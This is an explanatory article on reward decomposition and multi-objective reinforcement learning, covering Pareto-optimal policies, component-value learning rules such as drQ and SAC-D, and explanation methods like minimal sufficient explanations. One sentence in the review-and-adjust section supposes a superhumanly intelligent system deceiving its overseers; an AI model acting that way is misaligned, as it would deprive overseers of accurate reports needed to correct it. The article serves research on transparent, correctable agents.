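# Reward decomposition and Pareto-set policies: explaining and revising an agent's value trade-offs

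## Background: rewards, weights and Pareto-optimal policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. That one number often has to represent several things people want. A delivery robot should be quick, but it should also leave pedestrians at ease. Whoever writes its reward must decide how much comfort a faster trip is worth, and that decision is hard to recover from the combined number.

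Two techniques are meant to keep an agent's value trade-offs visible. Reward decomposition keeps a separate estimate for each named part of the reward, so people can read what the agent expects to gain and lose from an action. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a set of policies that balance the objectives differently, and people pick one after training.

### Rewards, returns and values

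At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, written s, and takes an action a. Its policy, π, is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The environment then sends back a reward r. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen, so even a mild discount favours the shorter route. If a task has a fixed and known length, γ can be 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards.

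An action value, or Q-value, is the return the agent can expect on average if it takes a particular action now and follows a given policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The condition at the end of the formula specifies the policy the agent follows after the action, and a Q-value means little without it. For example, turning into a crowded street may be a good move for a robot that slows down there and a bad one for a robot that does not. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act well by always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

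A scalar reward is a single number per step. It may be a known sum of parts or a bare score with no recorded parts. A vector reward records each part separately, and these parts are called reward components (much of the literature calls them objectives). With a vector reward, each step of the robot's trip yields one number for speed and one for comfort. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a recommender system at Pinterest whose reward also has two components. One of them is 1 if a request led to at least one "repin" (a user saving an item) and 0 otherwise.

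The formulas carry over entry by entry. Averaged over a policy's runs, the totals form its return vector:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where each r is now a list with one entry per component

A Q-value splits into component values in the same way. Each is the expected future total of one reward component if the agent takes a given action and then follows a stated policy.

### Five policies for a delivery robot

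Suppose the robot can follow one of five policies, and each policy's totals don't vary from trip to trip. The scales are invented, and a 0 for speed means the robot still arrives, but very late.

| Policy | Speed | Comfort | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The last column is a weighted sum. It multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results:

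score(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π)

Linear scalarisation combines the rewards into a single score, using positive weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, B has the best score. A, C and D all score 5, so the score doesn't show that A races past pedestrians while D creeps around them.

E is a poor choice whatever the weights, because B is both faster and more comfortable. The technical term is Pareto dominance. One policy π′ dominates another policy π if

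Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every component i, and Vᵢ(π′) > Vᵢ(π) for at least one.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the remaining four rows all qualify. A is the fastest and D the most comfortable, so neither is dominated. Only A is faster than B, but it doesn't dominate B because it has no comfort. C is also undominated, since the only more comfortable policy is D, which has no speed. To rank these four, someone has to say how much they value speed and comfort.

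*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) separates two terms that writers often confuse. The Pareto set is the set of Pareto-optimal policies, here A, B, C and D. The Pareto front is the set of their return vectors, here (10, 0), (7, 6), (3, 7) and (0, 10). The difference matters in practice because policies that are neighbours on the front can behave quite differently. In a toy task from the paper, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it, and policies with nearly the same returns head for opposite sides of the map. If one side were foreign waters, the operator would want to know which policies went there, and the return vectors would not show this.

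Weights are only one way to state a preference. A utility function is any rule u that turns a return vector into a single measure of how good it is for someone, and the weighted sum is the simplest case. A city might instead want the fastest robot with a comfort of at least 7. That rule selects policy C, which no choice of weights would select.

C's place in the Pareto set also depends on whether the robot may switch policies between trips. If it tosses a coin before each delivery to choose between B and D, it averages 3.5 for speed and 8 for comfort, which beats C on both. This is an improvement if the robot is judged on its average over many trips, but it may not be if each trip is judged separately. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a commuter. An employer who cares about punctuality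 over the month will let early days make up for late ones, but one who fines each late arrival will not. Similarly, a city that judges the robot by its monthly average should prefer the coin toss to C. If the city instead requires a comfort of 7 on every trip, the robot breaks the rule whenever the coin selects B, which is half the time. For simplicity, we assume from now on that the robot keeps to one policy.

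### Tuning by hand

Engineers ordinarily set rewards by trial and error rather than drawing up such a table. They assign rewards and penalties, train the agent, watch what it does, then change the numbers and retrain until the behaviour looks acceptable. Mone and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly all experts work this way, and they warn that small changes in the weights can produce drastically different behaviour after retraining.

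With the five policies, for example, moving the weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves B as the best policy, but moving it from 0.66 to 0.68 replaces B with A, and comfort falls from 6 to 0. An engineer who tried only the first change would conclude that the weight hardly matters.

Hayes and colleagues argue that the search in this workflow is partly blind, so an acceptable result may be far from the best available. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a device that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results, and the later one tried several utility functions and found better policies. This comparison supports a wider search, but it does not by itself show that a scalar reward could never have led to the better policies. Hayes and colleagues also object that the engineer ends up making somebody else's decision. For a water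 reservoir, a government should decide how to balance flood risk, irrigation and electricity, but the engineer sets that balance by choosing the penalty for a flood.

Preferences also change. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when energy is plentiful and carefully when energy is low. An agent that has learned only one balance needs more training after every such change. Hayes and colleagues also argue that some preferences cannot be expressed as a scalar reward at all, though other researchers dispute this.

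### The promise and the review-and-adjust cycle

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the expected benefits of explicit reward components. It argues that when something goes wrong, an agent with a scalar reward can report little more than the state it perceived and the fact that its action maximised its reward. A multi-objective agent could report which trade-off it made and what would have happened under other trade-offs, and people could then adjust it. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates part of this case for ethical settings, arguing that trade-offs between safety, fairness and efficiency should stay explicit.

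Vamplew and colleagues describe the adjustment as a "review-and-adjust" cycle, which they take from Hayes and colleagues. In the planning phase, the system computes a set of policies that covers the preferences people might have. For the robot, this phase produces A, B, C and D and discards E. In the selection phase, someone or the system itself picks the policy that best fits the current preferences. Suppose the delivery company picks A. The robot then executes A on the streets, and an overseer later reviews the outcome. The overseer may be a person, the agent itself or another AI system, and the review may follow an incident or be a regular inspection.

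The fix depends on the kind of fault. Suppose pedestrians complain, and A's logged rewards were 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, as predicted. The estimates were right but the company chose badly, so it can switch to B without new training.

Now suppose the company has been running B, which should earn 6 for comfort, but the logs show that it earns 2, perhaps because a new market has made the pavements more crowded. The estimate for B was wrong, and the other rows of the table may be out of date as well, so picking another policy from it is risky. The agent needs more training with the same two components. Vamplew and colleagues also prescribe more training for new situations in which the agent's value estimates have become very uncertain.

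A missing reward component takes the most work to fix. Speed and comfort may both turn out as predicted while residents complain about noise at night. No policy in the set took noise into account, so the designers have to add a component and train again. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic controller with a single component for pollution. Total pollution could be low even when pollution around a school was high, and someone finds the problem only by looking at a map of the results. The designers then split the component in two, one for the whole city and one for sensitive places.

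Separate reward components help an overseer tell a bad choice from a bad estimate. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. Asked why it did not swerve, an agent with a scalar value could answer only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate components, it could answer that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner might reply that the dog was never that close, which would mean the agent's estimate was wrong. Or the owner might accept the estimate but think the risk to the dog worth taking, which would mean the agent's trade-off was wrong. The owner could not make either objection from the scalar value alone. But separate components do not help with a concern that nobody thought to include among them.

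In a later version of the cycle, the agent does the review. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework in which the agent starts from a default policy, watches the user's reaction, such as a facial expression, infers what the user disliked and switches to another stored policy. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, this is not learning, because the stored policies stay fixed. They also acknowledge that the correction comes only after the user has put up with the unwanted behaviour, so some cases may also call for an explanation or for making amends.

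All of this is still a proposal. Vamplew and colleagues argue from cases and report no experiment with the cycle. The three papers that develop it share two authors, Vamplew and Dazeley, so they hardly count as independent support. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhumanly intelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They think oversight is still worth attempting, and that separate objectives would make such a system more transparent than a single one would.

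### Four questions

The promise bundles together claims that can fail separately. Transparency, the ability to see what the agent is trading against what, comes down to two questions:

1. Can people see what the agent expects for each component? At a junction, the robot's operator should be able to read how much speed and how much comfort each turn is likely to bring under the current policy.
2. Can people see the alternatives? An operator who knows that A earns (10, 0) does not yet know that giving up three points of speed would buy six of comfort.

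Revisability, the ability to change the trade-off after training, comes down to two more:

3. Can people switch without retraining?
4. Is the behaviour after the switch near the best for the new weights?

An agent trained with one fixed set of weights has only one policy to offer, even if it keeps component values, so people can see what that policy is expected to achieve but not what the alternatives would. A weight-conditioned policy, a single network that takes the weights as an input, accepts new weights immediately but may respond to them badly. Suppose the operator lowers the weight on speed to 0.3 and raises the weight on comfort to 0.7. The best policy is now D, with a score of 7. A network that still behaves like B scores 6.3, and one that behaves like E scores 5.3. In either case the robot still makes its deliveries, so the shortfall is easy to miss. Measuring it requires knowing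 the best possible score under the new weights, and outside a five-row table that usually means training another agent for comparison.

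## Learning a separate value for each reward component

An operator can see how much speed and comfort a turn is likely to bring only if the agent has learned a separate estimate for each. Splitting a Q-value into parts is simple in theory, but ensuring that all the parts describe the same behaviour is harder, and one influential method fails to do so.

### Why component values add up

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of m components:

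r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

Take any policy π and keep it fixed. Its Q-value is an average, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. A constant weight can also move outside an average, so we can regroup the terms by component:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(w₁r₁,ₜ + … + wₘrₘ,ₜ)] = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the component value for component i under π. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives the full proof, which holds for any policy, even a random one. The components may be complicated functions of the state, as long as the total reward is a weighted sum of them. A comfort reward, for example, could depend on the square of the robot's distance from the nearest pedestrian. A rule such as "the fastest robot with a comfort of at least 7" doesn't split this way because it isn't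 a weighted sum.

The component values must all be for the same policy. Among the delivery robot's five policies, A has the best speed, 10, and D has the best comfort, also 10. Combining those two values with equal weights gives a score of 10, but the robot can't follow A and D at once, and the best score any policy achieves is B's 6.5. In general, adding up each component's separate maximum gives a total at least as high as the best total a single policy can achieve, and often higher.

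*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made up of several subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent passes its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which selects the action with the highest sum. If the subagents learn with Sarsa, an algorithm that values the behaviour the whole agent follows, the result is globally optimal. If they learn with Q-learning, the whole agent does worse, because each subagent computes its values as if it would choose all later actions to maximise its own reward, but the arbitrator chooses them. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with the name of this fault, the "illusion of control".

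### Three update rules

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared three ways of learning component values and asked which of them could support explanations. Earlier work had mostly split rewards to speed up training. All three rules share one formula. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c for component c and arrives in state s′. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards a new target:

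Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)]

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. The target in square brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of future reward. That estimate requires a next action a′, and the rules differ only in which action they use for a′.

Suppose the robot arrives at a corner where it can cut through a crowd, for a further 8 points of speed and 1 of comfort, or take a side path, for 4 of speed and 6 of comfort. Both weights are 1, so the side path is better by 10 to 9. During training the robot explores: 10% of the time it picks one of the two routes at random. The three rules then give the corner these values, on average:

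| Rule | Next action a′ in the target | Speed | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | the best one for each component separately | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| drSARSA | the one the agent takes next, exploration included | 4.2 | 5.75 | 9.95 |
| drQ | the best one for the total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

No single route achieves HRA's total of 14, which combines the speed of one route with the comfort of the other. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced HRA to make learning faster, because the value of a component that depends on only a few features of the state is easier to learn than the value of the whole reward. In one test, an agent collects five fruits scattered over ten possible places in a grid. With one component per place, HRA clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-learning agent with an identical network. It also achieved above-human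 performance in Ms. Pac-Man.

Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that HRA's total is generally not a reliable guide to the optimal policy. In the fruit task, they got their best results from a variant that estimates the value of a uniformly random policy. Its component values add up to a consistent total because they all describe the same policy, but an operator would learn from them what a robot moving at random could expect.

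The original rule can even leave an agent stuck. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can go to one goal for a reward r₁, go to another for r₂, or wait. Reaching either goal ends the run. The first component values waiting at γr₁ because its target is calculated as if the agent will go to the first goal next. The second likewise values waiting at γr₂. If both rewards are 1 and γ is 0.99, waiting has a total value of 1.98 and going to either goal has a total value of 1, so the agent waits forever and collects no reward. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because waiting isn't tied with either goal.

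drSARSA avoids the problem by valuing what the agent really does during training. But an agent usually stops exploring once training ends, so its component values describe a slightly clumsier version of the agent that people will use. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that less exploration is not a cure. To explain why the robot turned left, an operator needs an accurate value for turning right as well, and the robot can learn that value only by trying it.

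drQ, short for decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the action with the highest total in the next state and then uses that action in every component's target. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted the rule from an algorithm for teams of agents. Laroche and colleagues had described the same idea as "empathic" planning, in which each part of the agent predicts its own rewards under the decisions of the whole.

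Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ learns the right component values when the task is small enough for the agent to store its estimates in a table. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and its step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate (Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞). Each Q_c(s, a) then converges with probability 1 to the value, for component c, of taking action a in state s and following the optimal policy afterward. The usual proof for Q-learning depends on every update being a contraction, which brings any two sets of estimates closer together. drQ's component updates don't appear to be contractions at first, but Juozapaitis and colleagues show that they become contractions after a finite number of updates.

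The theorem refers to the optimal policy as if there were only one, but two policies can have the same total value and different component values. With a weight of exactly 2/3 on speed, the robot's policies A and B both score about 6.67, even though A earns (10, 0) and B earns (7, 6), so the optimal total doesn't determine which pair of component values is correct. The proof also doesn't extend to neural networks, which any large task requires, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

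### CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues ran their most direct test in CliffWorld, a grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasure chests. The gold gives a reward of 10, the better chest 15, and a cliff −10. A run ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a chest. The grid is small enough that the researchers could compute the true component values of each learned policy and compare them with the agent's estimates.

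Neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA learned the optimal policy, and the errors in their component values fell almost to zero. HRA failed to learn the optimal policy, and its errors remained large. In the cell directly below the treasure, its agent should have moved up, but it kept moving right into a wall until the run ended.

The component values show why. For each of the three moves that would not end the run, HRA predicted both the treasure and some extra gold. The gold component was calculated as if the agent would go for the gold afterwards, and the treasure component as if it would go up to the chest. Under its actual policy, the agent did neither. An operator who took these values literally would conclude that the agent was heading for the gold.

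Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that drSARSA's values can mislead, but in CliffWorld those values were close to the true ones. The argument about exploration is therefore a stronger reason to doubt drSARSA than this test is, while both are reasons to doubt HRA.

Later work has largely kept drQ's way of choosing the next action. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes another method, RD², that chooses it the same way. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies this approach to a robot that decides where to act in a camera image, with one map of values per reward component. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, still presents drQ as the way to decompose rewards for explanation.

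### Continuous actions

HRA and drQ search through the available actions for the best one. This works when there are only a few actions, such as the exits at a junction, but not when there are infinitely many, such as the torques a motor can apply. Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training two kinds of network. The actor outputs an action, and the critic estimates Q-values, which are used to improve the actor. The critic estimates the value of the actor's current policy, so the additivity result applies directly.

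MacGlashan and colleagues use this to adapt a family of actor-critic algorithms. They give the critic one output per component and train each output on its own reward. To improve the actor, they use the weighted sum of the outputs. Their main example is SAC-D, a version of soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, and SAC-D treats this bonus as one more component.

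A naive implementation performed worse than SAC, and MacGlashan and colleagues had to make two changes to recover the lost performance. The first concerns SAC's two critics. SAC uses the lower of their estimates in its targets because an actor tends to exploit any overestimate. The naive version takes the lower estimate separately for each component. Suppose one critic estimates 5 for speed and 3 for comfort, and the other estimates 4 and 5. The lower estimates are 4 and 3, which add up to 7, even though the critics' totals are 8 and 9. SAC-D instead compares the totals and takes every component value from the critic with the lower total, which gives 5 and 3. This removes the extra pessimism and keeps the component values consistent with one critic.

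The second change balances the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the network's parameters. The components share most of a critic's layers, so an adjustment that improves one component's prediction may worsen another's. A component with very large errors can also dominate the adjustments. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning, reweights the components' gradients so that the component that benefits least from each step improves as much as possible. MacGlashan and colleagues found that CAGrad tended to give less weight to components with larger errors.

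They tested the algorithms on eight simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander, several walking robots and a four-legged "ant". They trained each algorithm ten times on each task, using settings that earlier researchers had chosen for SAC. Across all eight tasks, the naive version did significantly worse than SAC. SAC-D with CAGrad did slightly better than SAC on average, but its scores varied more. Without CAGrad, SAC-D did about as well as SAC or slightly worse on every task except the ant, where it did much worse.

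The ant seldom fails badly enough to end a run, so the critic had few endings to learn from and made very large errors on them. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed the endings, the gap between SAC-D and SAC narrowed considerably. They suggest that SAC may perform better because the ant's reward for moving forward and its penalty for effort partly cancel out when summed. If so, splitting a reward can make it harder to learn from, even though the agent's goal stays the same.

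CAGrad also slows training. On the harder of two bipedal walking tasks, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran only 26. SAC-D with CAGrad had the best scores, but each step took almost seven times as long as in ordinary SAC. A faster solver might reduce this slowdown.

Learned component values can be wrong, but keeping them separate makes some errors easier to notice. When Juozapaitis and colleagues trained HRA on a lunar lander, it produced huge positive values for components that only ever give penalties. They traced the fault to the optimiser, which introduced small positive errors early in training that then grew as the estimates were used to compute their own training targets. MacGlashan and colleagues saw the predicted crash penalty drift above zero and corrected it by capping its target at zero and penalising positive predictions. This made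 the predictions easier to interpret but didn't improve the policy the lander learned.

Several recent papers use separate values in new ways. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each component value further by time step. An operator could then see whether the robot's predicted loss of comfort comes at the next corner or near the end of the trip. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), a language model helps set the component weights during training, with the aim of learning skills more efficiently. The changing weights make it less obvious which trade-off the finished policy reflects. *Strategy Masking* (2025) gives particular behaviours their own values and lets users exclude some of those values when the agent chooses an action. Such changes can mean reusing values that describe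 the old policy, a problem MacGlashan and colleagues list among the limits of their method.

### Where the components come from

All of these learning rules require someone to choose the components first. In all eight tasks that MacGlashan and colleagues used, the reward code was already a sum, so the researchers only had to expose its terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues point to an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward combines more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. The engineers who write a reward therefore usually choose its components too, and they may choose them for training rather than explanation. If the reward is a single score, such as the output of a model trained on human ratings, there are no terms to expose.

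Even when the total reward is known, there is no single correct way to split it into components. Van Seijen and colleagues note that any reward has infinitely many decompositions, and they choose theirs to make learning easier. Suppose the delivery robot loses 2 points whenever it brakes sharply near a pedestrian. The designer could count this penalty under comfort or under a new safety component. The total reward stays the same, so the optimal policy does too. But the operator would read that the robot took a detour for comfort in the first case and for safety in the second, and both explanations would be consistent with the total reward.

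Components can also overlap. If comfort and safety both fall whenever the pavement is crowded, the operator may see two independent reasons for a detour that has only one cause. The component values alone don't identify the crowd as that cause. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to identify such causes by learning which features of the state matter for each component. Their method favours small sets of features and discourages the features chosen for one component from carrying information about another. It still needs a designer, because their Q-learning experiments take the reward components from the environment. They leave the harder task of learning how to split the reward for future work.

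Shaping rewards cause a further problem, because designers add them to guide the agent during training and they may have little to do with the final goal. The lunar lander is supposed to land safely without wasting fuel, but it also earns shaping rewards for staying upright, slowing down and approaching the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping rewards for velocity and distance decided almost everything the lander did near the pad, where they had expected the risk of a crash to dominate. MacGlashan and colleagues also found that shaping rewards kept a large influence on the lander throughout training, and they suggest that it may rely on them too heavily. This finding is useful to a designer, who could not have seen it in a single Q-value, but an operator who wants to know about safety gets an explanation mostly about shaping rewards.

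### Splitting reward code with a language model

A language model could help split the reward into components and name them. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers an operator's questions about a trained agent. The system gives a language model the reward function's Python code and a description of the machinery under control, then prompts it to write a new function that returns the components separately and to list a short name for each. If the code fails to run, another language model suggests a correction and the first one tries again. The system then simulates what the agent will do next and records each component over time. This requires a simulator, but the agent needs no retraining.

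Kim and colleagues report success rates for other parts of the system but none for splitting rewards, so their results don't show how often it would split an unfamiliar reward correctly. Given a few examples, the language model GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of explanation 97.5% of the time in a test of 90 queries, repeated ten times. In a test of how reliably the system could write alternative control policies, with ten requests and seven repetitions, the correcting model greatly reduced failures.

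Their only test case was also an easy one to split. The agent controls two pumps in a system of four connected water tanks, and it has to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. Its reward is already a sum of three terms:

r = −[100(error in lower tank 1)² + 100(error in lower tank 2)² + (change in pump settings)²]

A harder test would use long reward code in which several concerns interact. An automatic check could confirm that the new components add up to the original reward, but it would not detect a misleading name. Even in this simple example, the system's sample explanation misleadingly calls the third component "control effort", which sounds like the amount of work the pumps do. But the formula penalises changes in the pumps' settings, so a pump running steadily at full power would incur no penalty.

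The two upper tanks do not appear in the reward. The written explanation for one of the system's what-if simulations, which held the pumps at fixed settings for a while, describes large, slow oscillations, especially in those tanks. An operator can see the upper tanks' oscillations in the water-level plots, but no reward component measures them. However well the language model split the reward, the component values would not have shown an upper tank close to overflowing.

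## Explaining an action from its component values

If the component values are reliable, an operator who wants to know why the robot took one turn instead of another can compare the two turns one component at a time.

### The gaps between two actions

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a busy market square, which it can cross or go round. It crosses. This version of the robot has five reward components, and for each one we can subtract the value of going round from the value of crossing and multiply by the weight:

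Δᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = wᵢ[Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)]

| Component | Crossing minus going round |
|---|---|
| Arrival time | +4 |
| Battery | +3 |
| Smoothness | +1 |
| Pedestrian comfort | −5 |
| Noise | −1 |
| Total | +2 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list of gaps a reward difference explanation, or RDX, and draw it as a bar chart. (All their weights are 1, so their formula omits them.) Positive gaps are reasons for crossing, and negative gaps are reasons against it. Because the gaps add up to the difference between the two Q-values, they account for the agent's whole preference. Here, advantages of 8 outweigh disadvantages of 6, but an operator who saw only the total of +2 might think that little was at stake.

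Subtraction also removes whatever the two actions have in common. If the robot earns 20 points for completing the delivery by either route, a chart of its component values has a tall delivery bar for both actions, but the difference between the bars is zero.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

Five gaps are easy to read, but a reward with dozens of components would produce a crowded chart. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, which keeps only the most important gaps. It starts from the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

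d = Σ |Δᵢ|, over all components with Δᵢ < 0

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of positive gaps whose sum is greater than d

For the market square, d is 5 + 1 = 6. The gap for arrival time is only 4, but adding the gap for battery brings the sum to 7, which is enough without smoothness. A program can find the set by adding positive gaps, largest first, until the sum exceeds d.

The operator might then ask why the saving in time was not enough by itself. A second set answers this. Take the smallest gap out of MSX⁺ and call the sum of the rest v:

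v = (sum of the gaps in MSX⁺) − (smallest gap in MSX⁺)

MSX⁻ = the smallest set of negative gaps whose total size is greater than v

Without battery, v is 4, which is less than the comfort loss of 5, so MSX⁻ contains only comfort. The robot crossed because it would save time and battery, and it needed both reasons because the loss of comfort outweighs the time saved. The definition removes the smallest gap because if the explanation fails without its weakest reason, it also fails without any stronger one.

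If crossing were better on every component, there would be no disadvantage to outweigh, so Juozapaitis and colleagues would leave both sets empty. At the other extreme, justifying the choice may require every gap, which makes the MSX as long as the full list.

How much shorter the explanation usually is depends on the task. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues tested the idea on an agent that collects fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning. The agent has nine reward components, one for lightning and one for each place where fruit grows. In one state, moving right has four disadvantages compared with moving up, which total 0.20, but its three largest advantages outweigh them with a total of 0.22. Compared with moving left, an advantage of 0.14 from a single fruit component outweighs disadvantages of about 0.12. One component was enough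 for the vast majority of action pairs. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small grid in which eight of the nine components are for fruit.

These explanations are also short because they compare only two actions. Under an earlier definition by Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), an explanation had to show that the best action beat every alternative. Erwig and colleagues point out that this takes more reasons when the action beats different alternatives for different reasons.

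The length of an MSX also depends on how the designer has divided the reward. Suppose the designer splits arrival time into walking and waiting at crossings, with a gap of +2 for each. The robot's choice and the total stay the same, but it now takes three gaps (battery, walking and waiting) to exceed 6. This raises v to 5. The comfort loss equals v but doesn't exceed it, so MSX⁻ has to include noise as well. The original version would not have mentioned noise, even to a resident worried about it, because an MSX selects gaps by size and the largest gaps may not be the ones a particular reader cares about.

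Simple subtraction works because the total is a weighted sum. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) extends the idea to agents that combine their predictions non-linearly. It uses integrated gradients to divide the difference between two network outputs among the network's inputs, then looks for a minimal sufficient set among the shares. The agent must also choose its actions using the same predictions that appear in the explanation, because otherwise the explanation could look sensible but have nothing to do with the choice.

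### How much one component moves the action

An RDX needs a second action for comparison, and a robot choosing its exact speed has infinitely many. MacGlashan and colleagues propose a measure called influence, which does not need one. It is the distance the chosen action would move if the reward lost one component. In its ideal form it compares two optimal policies, one for the full reward and one for the reward without component i:

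Iᵢ*(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

Computing this would require training another agent for every component, so MacGlashan and colleagues approximate it in two steps. They first keep the component values the agent has already learned and compare the action with the highest total to the one that would have the highest total without component i.

Suppose a robot is choosing a speed a, in metres per second. Progress has a value of −(a − 2)², comfort has a value of −3(a − 1)², and completing the delivery is worth 20 at any speed. The total is highest at 1.25. Without progress the robot would choose 1, and without comfort it would choose 2, so their influences, measured by how far the chosen speed moves, are 0.25 and 0.75. Delivery has by far the largest value but no influence, because it adds the same 20 points at every speed and the robot would still choose 1.25 without it. A component can also have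 little influence because a stronger one outweighs it.

The second step avoids searching for the best action. It uses gradients, which measure how steeply a value changes as the action changes:

Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖ = λ|wᵢ| ‖∇Qᵢ(s, a)‖

Here λ is a fixed step size. The second equality holds because removing component i subtracts wᵢQᵢ from the total. The measure therefore depends on how steep the component's value is at the chosen action, and a flat component like delivery again scores zero.

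However, the two approximations can disagree. At a speed of 1.25, the slope of progress is +1.5 and the slope of comfort is −1.5, so the gradient version gives them equal influence, even though removing comfort would move the speed three times as far as removing progress. The gradient version always gives two opposing components equal influence when they are the only components and no small change of action would improve the total. It is more informative when there are several components or when the agent is still learning.

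MacGlashan and colleagues usually divide each influence by the sum of the influences and plot the shares over time. In one run of a two-legged walker on an obstacle course, the reward for moving forward had the largest share most of the time. The penalty for falling had the largest share when the walker was close to a pit and when it got stuck at an obstacle. When it was stuck, the walker apparently valued staying upright more than trying to get past.

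The same penalty also dominated early in training, when many agents barely moved. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected it was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight near zero and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten training runs, the agents made significantly more forward progress early on. This supports the diagnosis better than the plot alone, because the researchers acted on it and behaviour changed as they had predicted.

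### When the rewards should arrive

A component value adds up rewards from the whole future, so it hides their timing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Split by time step, they look very different:

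| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner. Towers and colleagues retrained agents for three Atari games to make such forecasts. They found little effect on the agents' scores, though training ran about 10% slower.

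Towers and colleagues left the combination with reward components for future work. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* provides it:

Q(s, a) = Σₕ γʰ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ,ₕ(s, a)

Rᵢ,ₕ is the reward the agent can expect from component i after h steps. To find it, the method learns the expected total over the first step, the first two steps and so on, then subtracts each total from the next. It can do this even for actions the policy would not choose, which allows comparison with the chosen action. It can also forecast the probability of an event, such as running out of fuel, instead of a reward.

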